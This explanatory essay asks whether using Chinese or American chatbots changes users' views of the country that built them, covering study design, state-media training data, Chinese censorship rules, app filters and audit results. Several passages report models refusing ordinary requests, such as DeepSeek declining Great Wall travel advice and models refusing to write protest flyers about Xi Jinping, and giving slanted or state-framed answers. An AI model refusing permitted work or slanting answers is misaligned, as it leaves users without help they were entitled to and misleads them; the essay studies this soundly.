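# Do chatbots shift users' attitudes toward the country that built them?

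## The question and what would count as an answer

People in most countries now use chatbots from abroad, chiefly from the United States or China, and long use might change what they think of the country that built the chatbot. This could happen with American chatbots as much as with Chinese ones. No published study seems to have tested this directly by randomly assigning people to use one country's chatbot for months and then asking how they see that country. Researchers have studied parts of the process, but a finding about one part doesn't show whether long use changes attitudes.

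A student in Nairobi might use DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, every day for coursework and job applications, and occasionally to ask about the news. After a year, she thinks better of China. The chatbot may have described Chinese policy favorably, or it may simply have worked well and she gave China some of the credit. Her opinion may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as a cousin's scholarship to Wuhan or a year of bad headlines about Washington. The same uncertainty applies to a student in São Paulo who uses ChatGPT and has changed her mind about the United States. To answer the question, a study has to establish which of the student's opinions changed and what she would think now if she had never used the chatbot.

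### Four outcomes

"What she thinks of China" covers at least four things, and surveys ask about them separately.

| Outcome | A typical question |
|---|---|
| Factual belief | Does the United States recognize Beijing's sovereignty over Taiwan? (It does not.) |
| Country favorability | Is your opinion of China very favorable, somewhat favorable, somewhat unfavorable or very unfavorable? |
| Approval of the political system | Does China's government respect the personal freedoms of its people? |
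| Position on a dispute | Should Taiwan be part of China, become formally independent, or stay as it is? |

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes a factual error by DeepSeek. Asked whether Taiwan is part of China, the model answered yes and wrongly added that Washington had acknowledged Beijing's sovereignty. A user could believe the false claim about Washington and still want Taiwan to govern itself.

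The favorability and freedoms questions follow Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), which also shows that answers to the two can differ widely. In Kenya, 76 percent of adults had a favorable view of China in spring 2026, and 62 percent thought its government respects its people's freedoms. In Brazil the figures were 46 and 22 percent. So many Brazilians like China without thinking its government respects freedoms, and a chatbot that made them like China more might not change their view of its government. A study that reports only "pro-China attitudes" can't show which of the two opinions changed.

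Pew also measures favorability with a "feeling thermometer", which *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy, 2026) describes. Respondents rate their feelings toward a country from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), with 50 as neutral. This scale can detect small changes that the four-point question would miss.

### Two routes from a chatbot to an opinion

Governments care about favorability partly because of soft power. The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term, and E-International Relations' *The Concept of Soft Power and AI* quotes his definition: "the ability to obtain preferred outcomes by attraction rather than coercion or payment." Because Nye defines soft power by outcomes, though people often reduce it to films and food, a warmer thermometer reading is at most one part of it. The Kenyan student's improved opinion gives Beijing soft power only if it eventually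 raises the chance of an outcome Beijing wants.

A chatbot could improve that opinion in two ways. A *content effect* is a change in a user's view of a country that comes from what the chatbot says. A *product-image effect* comes from the chatbot's quality, whatever it says. The student reasons that a country able to give away something this good must be doing well. Kevin Xu, a technology investor quoted in ChinaFile, had something similar in mind when he wrote that "open source is the equivalent of soft power in tech." Only the product-image effect requires the student to know, or believe she knows, where the chatbot comes from. The content effect could even be stronger on someone who has no idea.

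Either effect can also go in the opposite direction. According to ChinaFile, an early DeepSeek model would show the user its reasoning on a forbidden subject, then delete it and say it could not answer. Seeing that could easily lower someone's opinion of China.

For a content effect to favor the developer's country, several conditions must hold at once. The answers must carry a *national slant*, a systematic tilt toward one country's government, positions or interests, measured against a stated benchmark. Audits, which ask models a fixed set of questions and score the replies, find this slant in some models on some subjects. The student must also ask about one of those subjects, which she may seldom do. Carl Franzen of the technology site VentureBeat told ChinaFile that businesses use these models for business problems, where a customer is far more likely to ask about an order than about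 Tiananmen. Students ask different questions than customers do, but their homework questions are also mostly about subjects other than Taiwan.

Suppose she does ask, and the answer is slanted. It still has to persuade her, the change has to last beyond that afternoon, and the answer has to differ from what her *comparison source* would have told her. The comparison source is whatever she would have consulted otherwise, such as another chatbot, a search engine or the news. If her usual newspaper would have given her the same friendly account of a Chinese-built port, the chatbot's friendliness made no difference. An accurate answer can also change her mind a good deal if her usual source is hostile and wrong. That would be a real content effect with no slant in it, and hardly anyone would want to prevent it.

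If any of these conditions fails, slant has no effect. For example, even a heavily slanted model won't shift a user's attitudes this way if they only ask it to fix spreadsheet formulas.

### Why audits and opinion polls cannot settle it

An audit examines the first condition. It measures models' answers and collects no data on users' opinions. *AI’s Country-of-Origin Effect*, a post from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, nevertheless draws conclusions about users from model answers alone. Its author asked ChatGPT, the French system Mistral and DeepSeek why America supports Ukraine, and found differences in wording and emphasis. DeepSeek's reply presented American aid as a cheap way to weaken a rival, but also listed Russian war crimes. From this the post infers that DeepSeek's users "may come to regard Russia very negatively" and may think badly of the United States too. That may be right,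 but a test with one prompt and no users can't show it, and the mixed reply makes even the direction of an effect hard to guess.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes a similar leap on a larger scale. Its joint report with the House's China committee argues that a company adopting a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. That is a claim about the model's behavior, not about whether a customer's view of China shifts afterwards.

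Surveying people instead to see whether DeepSeek users like China more than others do would prove very little, because people choose their chatbots. The users may well like China more, but they may have done so before they started using DeepSeek. Research on state television shows the same problem. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) cites earlier work finding that few people choose to watch Chinese state media and that those who do already feel warmly toward China. A survey would find a strong link between watching the broadcasts and liking China even if the broadcasts had changed no one's mind.

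Other differences between users and non-users, probably including age, can also produce a link. In Brazil, around six in ten adults under 35 view China positively and about as many view the United States positively, compared with roughly four in ten of those aged 50 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *How do views of the U.S. and China compare in Latin America?* (2026). If young Brazilians also use chatbots more, chatbot users will look friendlier to both countries even if chatbots have no effect on their views. An analyst can adjust for age, but not for everything that leads one person to install DeepSeek and another ChatGPT, because much of it never appears in a questionnaire.

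Trends over time are even weaker evidence of chatbots' influence. Chatbots spread during years in which opinion of China rose and opinion of the United States fell, and Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) documents the reversal across most of 36 countries. In Canada, one of the sharper cases, the share of people with a favorable view of the United States dropped from 57 to 33 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share with a favorable view of China rose from 14 to 44 percent. DeepSeek has had little uptake in North America, so a Chinese chatbot probably didn't cause this shift. If American chatbots were pushing opinion the other way, stronger influences outweighed them. Laura Silver, a Pew researcher quoted in Axios' *China surpasses U.S. in global favorability, poll finds* (2026), linked part of the damage to America's image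 to the outbreak of war.

Random assignment deals with these problems together. If a coin toss decides who gets DeepSeek and who gets ChatGPT, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics and prior feeling about China, and in traits nobody measured. They also live through the same events and news. If their attitudes later differ by more than chance would explain, the assignment must be the cause. Incerti and colleagues used this method for short videos. They built a working copy of the TikTok app and randomly assigned more than 8,500 Americans to feeds containing pro-China influencers, Chinese state media or unrelated entertainment. They then measured favorability and opinions of China's economy and political system as separate outcomes. Each person watched for about four minutes, far less than a year of daily use, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots.

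The comparison group determines what such an experiment can show. If students given DeepSeek end up warmer toward China than students given ChatGPT, DeepSeek could have made its users warmer, ChatGPT could have made its users cooler, or both. Only a third group that keeps its old habits can distinguish these explanations.

### Points and standardized effects

Experiments report changes in two ways. Suppose that after six months the students assigned to DeepSeek rate China at 63 on the thermometer on average and the comparison group rates it at 60. The shift is 3 points on a 100-point scale. To judge whether that is much, it helps to know how widely people differ to begin with. The standard deviation measures this: roughly, how far a typical person's rating lies from the average. Cohen's *d*, the usual standardized effect size, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard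 deviation. If the standard deviation is 25 points,

$$d = \frac{63 - 60}{25} = 0.12.$$

If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.12 places the average DeepSeek student above about 55 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the students' initial ratings had varied less, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 3 points would give a *d* of 0.3. A standardized effect can therefore look large because the people in the study were similar, so it helps to have both the difference in points and *d*.

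The effect size, *d*, also depends on which standard deviation the shift is divided by. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), an experiment with chatbots presented as American or Chinese, participants' average attitude score rose 10.4 points, from 25.41 before a conversation to 35.78 after it, with a reported *d* of 0.59. But the standard deviation also rose, from 13.80 to 22.15. Dividing by the earlier figure gives a *d* of 0.75, while dividing by the later one gives 0.47. The wider spread also suggests that the conversations moved some people a lot and others hardly at all, which an average does not show.

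Neither number measures the change in the percentage of people who view a country favorably. In Brazil, the share of people who view China favorably fell 5 percentage points, from 51 percent in 2025 to 46 percent in 2026. That share changes only when people enter or leave the favorable half of the scale, so a country's average thermometer reading could rise by 3 points while the share barely changed.

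### Who uses whose chatbots

The widest cross-country estimates of use come from Microsoft. The Decoder reported from the company's figures that about one person in six worldwide used a generative AI tool in the second half of 2025. The next round, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), covers people aged 15 to 64 and puts the share at 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates. In Kenya it is 8.7 percent, according to iAfrica, so the student in Nairobi belongs to a small minority. Microsoft models these numbers from usage data from its own products, then corrects for each country's devices and internet access. The estimates depend heavily on that correction in places where people mostly use phones.

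Estimates of chatbot use by the chatbot's country of origin are rougher. DeepSeek had an estimated 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 49 percent in Cuba, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). It did well where American services face restrictions, and often where Huawei and other Chinese makers sell phones with DeepSeek as the default chatbot. Its use stayed low in Europe and North America, where American systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini have most of the market. The African market is more contested, with DeepSeek use two to four times higher than elsewhere. That growth may speed up, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026). We can't tell from the multiple what share of Kenyan users chose DeepSeek over ChatGPT.

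Besides apps, many Chinese developers release *open-weight* models, publishing the numerical parameters so that anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. Downloads of Chinese open models have passed 10 billion, according to a Chinese ministry figure reported in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites six-month figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face: more than 3 billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen, 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times and a single copy may serve a million customers.

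Traffic data have a different gap. OpenRouter passes software developers' requests to models from many companies. In the week to November 22, 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes 111 trillion to the six Chinese models among the top nine and 19 trillion to the three American ones. It warns against reading this as world market share, because the count leaves out consumer apps, including ChatGPT's, and everything developers buy directly from the model makers.

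Many people who use a Chinese model have no way of knowing it. Airbnb's assistant for guests and hosts runs on a customized Qwen and handles about 80,000 exchanges a day on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb paid Alibaba nothing for the model, so spending records don't show how widely Chinese models are used either. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can rename such a model and pass it on inside other products "without disclosing its origin." A guest who sees only Airbnb's name cannot credit China for good service, which rules out a product-image effect. A content effect is also very unlikely when the conversation is about a late check-in.

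Some general-purpose models are built on a foreign base. Singapore's SEA-LION v4, made for Southeast Asian languages, is built on the Chinese model Qwen, according to People's Daily, and the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had altered to remove political censorship. People can ask these systems about Taiwan or the South China Sea, and any slant that survived the alterations would reach them under a Singaporean or American name. A survey that asks people which chatbot they use and groups them by the country its brand comes from will misclassify many of them.

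## How a country's outlook gets into a model's answers

A chatbot's answers about China or the United States depend first on the text the model learned from, then on the training that turned it into an assistant, the laws its developer must obey, any filters the app adds, and the language of the question. Each of these can introduce a country's outlook, often without anyone intending it. Only some of this slant remains when another company downloads the model and runs its own copy.

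### Training text

A language model first learns to predict the next word fragment in a large collection of text, most of it from the open web. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model most of its facts and also its habits of description, such as whether it tends to call a country a "democracy" or an "autocracy". The collection over-represents publishers that release a lot of text for free. Many newspapers put their articles behind paywalls, and some are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data. State media often charge nothing, and government censorship removes criticism that a web crawler would otherwise have collected.

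*State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026 by Waight, Yang and colleagues, traces this process for China in six linked studies. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that they had identified as following government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call this material state-coordinated media. In the first study, they searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web crawls, for documents that share long runs of wording with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of those searched. Using the same method, they found only a twelfth as many matches to Chinese Wikipedia.

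Matches were more common than average among documents that mention particular Chinese leaders and political institutions, where between 3 and 24 percent matched, depending on the name. Only 12 percent of all matched documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other pages that had repeated the wording, so a developer who excluded official websites would still collect most of the material.

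OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state-coordinated media in their models. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that media, gave the first ten words of each to five of the companies' models, and compared the continuations with the originals. Between 3 and almost 10 percent of the continuations were near copies, depending on the model. The rates were no higher for common phrases from the wider Chinese web. The training data therefore probably included wording from state-coordinated media, though memorizing a phrase doesn't show that it changed any answer.

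To test for such a change, the third study, by Waight and colleagues, took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese text. The sets were scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media matched to the scripted ones by topic and date, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. Every version then got the same English-language training in answering questions. Almost 80 percent of the time, a model further trained on only 6,400 scripted articles answered Chinese-language questions about China's politics more favorably to the government than the base model did.

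All three sets pushed answers in that direction, so Chinese text in general explains part of the change. But the scripted articles had the largest effect, larger even than that of state-controlled news about the same events. After training each version on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on web pages still answered yes, as the base model had. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The training also changed answers in other languages, most of all those whose writing overlaps with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. English answers changed too, but less.

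It is uncertain how far this applies to a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles last, and models tend to retain later material better. A commercial developer mixes such articles into trillions of other words. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. It is good evidence of that, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect in ChatGPT.

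A downloaded model keeps the slant from its training text because the slant is in its parameters. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular texts without damaging the model. But their own experiment suggests that training on a few thousand articles can make a small model's answers more favorable to Beijing, so a company running its own copy could presumably offset some of the slant by training it on different articles.

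American text also gets in through training data, and in larger amounts, because English dominates the training data of most large models. Its effect is harder to identify. English-language journalism contains a lot of criticism of the American government, so a model trained on it won't necessarily favor that government. The model may instead pick up American assumptions about which events matter and what to call them. A student in São Paulo who asks about a coup in Latin America could get an account built around the questions American reporters asked at the time. That would be a national slant if it favored American positions over those of the countries involved. Waight and colleagues did not retrain a model on American news, so they have no American figure to compare with the one for scripted Chinese articles. Chinese developers also train on English text, so some of this outlook probably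 reaches DeepSeek's users too.

A country's outlook can get into a model's answers without anyone planning it. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, and almost all appeared before ChatGPT existed. They were written for Chinese newspaper readers and ended up in American models because American companies collected the text. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, but they worry that governments will now see an opportunity. Some may already have. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of the ratings company NewsGuard on state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media, "often with the primary purpose of infecting the AI models." A user can't tell from an answer whether someone planted its slant or a crawler picked it up by accident, and the answer is equally persuasive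 either way. The difference matters for deciding whom to blame and what to fix.

### Post-training

After pre-training, a model only continues text. In post-training, the developer trains it on sample answers and then rewards the kinds of answers preferred by human raters or by another model standing in for them. The developer's written guidelines and the raters' own judgment both influence this stage. Post-training affects what the model refuses, how firmly it takes sides, and what it treats as a balanced answer.

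A country's outlook can enter a model through the people who rate its answers. A rater from Ohio may give high marks to an answer that lays out Taipei's and Beijing's claims side by side, while a rater from Chengdu may find the same answer offensive because it treats a question she considers settled as open. The model learns to produce answers that score well. American developers also hire raters abroad, so an American company's model won't necessarily have an American outlook. But those raters follow the company's instructions, which may carry more of the country's outlook than the raters do. How much either one contributes to national slant is largely unknown.

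Company decisions have visibly changed American chatbots' political behavior. Waight and colleagues mention two cases. xAI said an unauthorized change to the response software of its chatbot Grok had steered it toward the racial politics of South Africa. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicized historically inaccurate ones. Google had meant to correct for a lack of diversity and said the tool sometimes overcompensated. Neither change promoted the United States, but both show how a decision by one company, or one employee, can affect a chatbot's users everywhere at once.

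Post-training changes the model's parameters, so the slant it adds is also present in downloaded copies. This slant is easier to undo than slant from pre-training, because a new owner can post-train the model again with different samples and rewards, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. The Grok change, by contrast, was in the software around the model, so a company running its own copy of the parameters would not have been affected.

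### Legal duties on the developer

Chinese law dictates some of those choices. Regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues quote the measures' central requirement that a service "uphold the core socialist values." The same requirement rules out answers that could threaten national security or break other laws. Article 4 also prohibits content that damages the country's image. This comes close to legally requiring chatbots to favor China when they answer questions about it.

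A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out procedures for meeting the general duty. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion, and it supports their testing and registration. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

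The rules first require developers to sample each source of training text before collecting from it, and to leave out any source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy." After collection, developers must sample again and filter everything that remains. They may use foreign text, a category that includes text from Hong Kong and Taiwan, but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. People who label data for post-training must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws. At least one auditor must approve every item of data meant to make the model's answers safer. Safety here covers politics as well as dangerous advice.

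The standard then requires that at least 90 percent of the finished model's sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks. The test uses outputs before any further processing, so a developer can't pass by adding a strict filter. The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to elicit illegal content, and answer all others. Developers can't comply by making the model refuse every political question, so they have a reason to teach it acceptable answers on sensitive subjects. A foreign reader would find those answers more informative, and perhaps more persuasive, than a refusal.

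Practice may be looser than the rules. CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models. The 90 percent threshold also allows many answers that a censor would dislike.

The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public within China, so a company in Virginia that runs a downloaded copy of Alibaba's Qwen for American customers has no duties under them. But if Alibaba trained the model to meet Chinese requirements, those customers still get answers shaped by that training.

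American law has no counterpart for public chatbots, though the federal government has set neutrality terms for some models it buys. American companies are therefore much freer to decide how their models discuss the United States, which removes one cause of slant but not the others.

### Filters around the model

A Chinese developer can't fully rely on training to keep a model within the law, because the model may produce a forbidden sentence even in reply to a harmless question. So developers add separate filters to their apps. Ablove and colleagues, whose study appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, found where these filters operate by intercepting the traffic between their own browsers and the apps' servers. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with the help of three experts on Chinese censorship. In March 2025 they put the questions to five services in English, simplified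 Chinese and traditional Chinese, trying each question five times.

All five services blocked some questions before the model began to answer, and cut off or removed some answers while the model was writing them. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes stopped after searching the web but before writing anything. The table gives the number of questions, out of 80, that each service blocked at least once.

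| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The researchers chose questions likely to trigger censorship, so these counts don't describe ordinary use. They do show that writing in English only slightly reduces censorship. Qwen even blocked two sovereignty questions in English that it usually answered in Chinese.

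Except in Baidu-Chat, filters that blocked a question once blocked it on every try. Filters on answers were erratic, because the model words its answer differently each time and only some versions contain a forbidden term. They also blocked politically harmless answers. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model wrote two bland sentences naming Xi Jinping and describing his influence. The server sent them to the browser, and then the app replaced them with a warning about inappropriate content.

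A filter of this kind can block an answer but can't make it friendlier to Beijing. Blocking can still matter to someone who would otherwise have come across criticism while asking about something else.

The apps also influence answers through web search, because the model bases its reply partly on the pages the search returns. Baidu-Chat linked to Baidu's own domain 45 percent of the time, and Doubao took 22 percent of its results from a news platform that its parent company owns. Yet the services' results also included Wikipedia and the New York Times, which China blocks.

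Ablove and colleagues found none of these filters in the open-weight versions of the models. A company that downloads DeepSeek gets whatever slant is in the parameters, but not the app's blocking or search results. Audits of the app and the downloaded model can therefore reach different conclusions and both be right. The filters may have changed since March 2025, because all five services update often.

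### The language of the question

A model can describe a government differently depending on the language of the question. When someone writes in Chinese, the model draws more heavily on what it learned from Chinese text, including text produced by the state. Waight and colleagues used this difference between languages in their remaining three studies to look for the influence of state media in commercial models, which they couldn't retrain.

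In the fourth study, researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. They translated each pair of answers into one language to hide which was which, then asked nine research assistants which answer reflected better on its subject. The assistants picked the Chinese-language answer 75.3 percent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time on other questions, about what chance would produce. The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more systems, and found the same pattern in GPT-4o and two Claude models. Some models also gave friendlier answers in Chinese on questions about Russia and North Korea. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States, so the Chinese-language answers were not simply more hostile to the West.

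The fifth study still found the tilt when it replaced the researchers' questions with real ones about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of Chinese-language political requests from the logs, half were for a piece of writing, usually for school or work, and 30 percent were for information or opinions. A slanted description may therefore end up in a student's own essay.

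The sixth study went beyond China, to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. In such cases, one government's control of the press can affect much of the text available in that language. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its national language was the more favorable one. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favorable, or the English ones were slightly more so. This is a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ from the others in many ways. The pattern largely held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the benchmark.

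The 75.3 percent figure measures how often the Chinese-language answer was friendlier, not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were always warmer by a single adjective would score 100 percent. The comparison also can't show which answer was more accurate. The English benchmark isn't neutral, so some of the gap could come from English-language hostility to Beijing.

Waight and colleagues also acknowledge that their collection of state-coordinated media is incomplete, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that wasn't trained on state media. Each study alone has other possible explanations, but they argue that state influence best explains all six together. The combined results are persuasive evidence that this influence exists, but much weaker evidence of how large it is.

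The models were also old by the time the paper appeared, since the team collected its answers between late 2023 and early 2025 from systems such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. The team has since repeated several of the tests on models from 2026. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, all nine newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek gave friendlier answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The team left out questions that a model refused in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The results for those two therefore cover only the questions they answered in both languages. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also persists. In *Memorization Evidence*, newer models completed more of the state's phrases from memory than older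 ones did, but the team gave them clearer instructions and more room to answer, which may account for part of the rise.

One newer result shows how a language comparison can mislead. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap, with the Chinese answer friendlier in only about 59 percent of comparisons. The reason is that its English answers already used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy." To catch this kind of case, *Cross-Model Audit* also compares different models' answers in the same language. Each combination of model and language gets a strength score *s*, estimated so that the odds of one answer beating another for friendliness equal the ratio of their scores:

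$$\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \frac{s_i}{s_j}$$

On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was by far the most favorable to China in both languages. Judging whether a Kenyan user's view of China might shift requires the comparison between models, because that user will probably write to DeepSeek in English or Swahili and will rarely see the tilt in ChatGPT's Chinese-language answers.

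That tilt is also the opposite of what people usually worry about, which is that a chatbot will favor the country that built it. A Chinese speaker in Malaysia who asks ChatGPT about Xi Jinping uses an American product and may get a friendlier picture of China than an English speaker would. If the answer changes his opinion, it benefits China rather than the United States. A study that measured only his view of the United States, on the assumption that every model favors its home country, would miss this change.

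### The user's location

Location seems to matter less than language, at least for the filters in Chinese apps. Ablove and colleagues ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found that the apps blocked questions in the same way in all three. A user who tells a chatbot where she lives might still get a different answer, because the model can infer from this which laws or customs apply.

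Models sometimes apply a country's speech laws to people outside that country. Researchers for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten models, nine of them American. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) compares requests for political criticism about five countries that restrict such speech with the same requests about five freer countries. The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the freer ones, according to the Board's *An Export We Don’t Want*.

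Models from different American companies behaved very differently, which the averages don't show. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested protest flyers against Donald Trump but none of the five against Xi Jinping. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did the same, and once explained that criticizing government leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Because Llama is an open-weight model, other companies can run it on their own servers, where it may well show the same reluctance. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

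An American chatbot that will mock the American president but not the Chinese one is hardly promoting its home country, but it isn't necessarily obeying Beijing either. According to a summary by the Digital Constitutionalism Network (DCN), the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor stresses that the study doesn't establish a cause. The pattern could come from biased training data, safety measures that interact in unforeseen ways, or a developer's failure to check.

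## What audits of Chinese, American and other models find

An auditor first chooses the questions, which limits what the audit can find. Questions about dissidents and massacres will expose censorship if there is any, but reveal little about a chatbot's answers on wages or football. The auditor then puts each question to several models, usually in more than one language. Because answers vary, a careful auditor asks the same question repeatedly and reports an average.

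Scoring the answers is hard, partly because an audit can produce hundreds of thousands of them, too many for a small team to read. Many auditors therefore have a language model score the answers and then check a sample of the scores by hand. Both people and models need a benchmark to score against. Whether a government deserves its people's trust has no correct answer, unlike the year of an election, so the auditor has to decide what a neutral answer would look like.

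### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks who Liu Xiaobo was. He was a Chinese writer who called for an end to one-party rule, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in prison, and died in custody in 2017. The table below gives four poor answers and the scores that two audits would probably give them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, 2026) counted refusals and "completely inaccurate" answers, which fail to convey the key facts. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an audit by the testing company Vals AI, scored answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China).

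| Kind of answer | Example | Pan and Xu | Ozerov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | I'm sorry, I can't discuss this. | Refusal | 0, +1 or left out |
| Omission | He was a literary critic from Changchun. | Completely inaccurate | Probably 0 |
| False statement | He was a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. | Completely inaccurate | Probably 0 |
| Official framing | He won a Nobel Prize, but he was a criminal rightly convicted under Chinese law. | Probably accurate | +1 |

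The answer that Liu was a Japanese scientist is real and came from a Chinese model that Pan and Xu tested. The other three answers are hypothetical. Only the last one is an argument for Beijing's position, and it would probably pass a fact-check.

Auditors disagree most about how to score refusals. Vals AI lets readers of its results count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 (favorable to Beijing) or leave it out. When Waight and colleagues compared answers in pairs, a refusal typically lost to a real answer, according to *Model Audit*, so refusing in Chinese made a model's Chinese answers look less friendly to Beijing.

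### Refusals and errors in older models

Pan and Xu took their 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had individually blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. They tested four Chinese and five American models, some from 2023 and others from 2025, and generally asked each question 100 times.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese and American models differed less in accuracy. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. BaiChuan may have made few errors partly because it answered so few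 questions.

Some of the inaccurate responses disputed the question's premise. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Other responses left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model said the government managed the internet lawfully and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites.

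Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese regulation explains much of the difference in refusals, but they also tested other explanations. Asking in English reduced the Chinese models' refusals by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese training text isn't the main cause. The gap was far smaller on 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics, where the Chinese models should also have done badly if they were simply less capable. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, but it also came out of a university, which may explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their comparison doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

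Pan and Xu argue that refusals most hurt poorly informed users, who ask in order to learn, whereas well-informed users often ask just to test the model. Refusals also occur in harmless conversations. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Such a refusal would probably irritate a tourist and would not improve China's image.

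### Current models endorse more than they refuse

In an audit published in October 2026, Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models, which answered in their own words. By then, most Chinese models had largely stopped refusing to answer such questions. Vals AI counted an answer as pro-China if it agreed with official Chinese positions, described the government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or sided with government authority on a question of values.

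The six most pro-China models in its ranking of 25 were all Chinese: DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.8 Max, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. The order below them followed nationality less closely. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 came seventh. China's MiMo V2.6 Pro came fourteenth, behind three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Three OpenAI models and xAI's Grok 4.7 took the last four places. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are, so neighbors may barely differ.

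Chinese models also criticize Beijing at times. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described the violations as extensively documented. But recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's often endorsed the official position and rarely refused to answer. This fits the Chinese standard described earlier, which penalizes developers whose models refuse too often.

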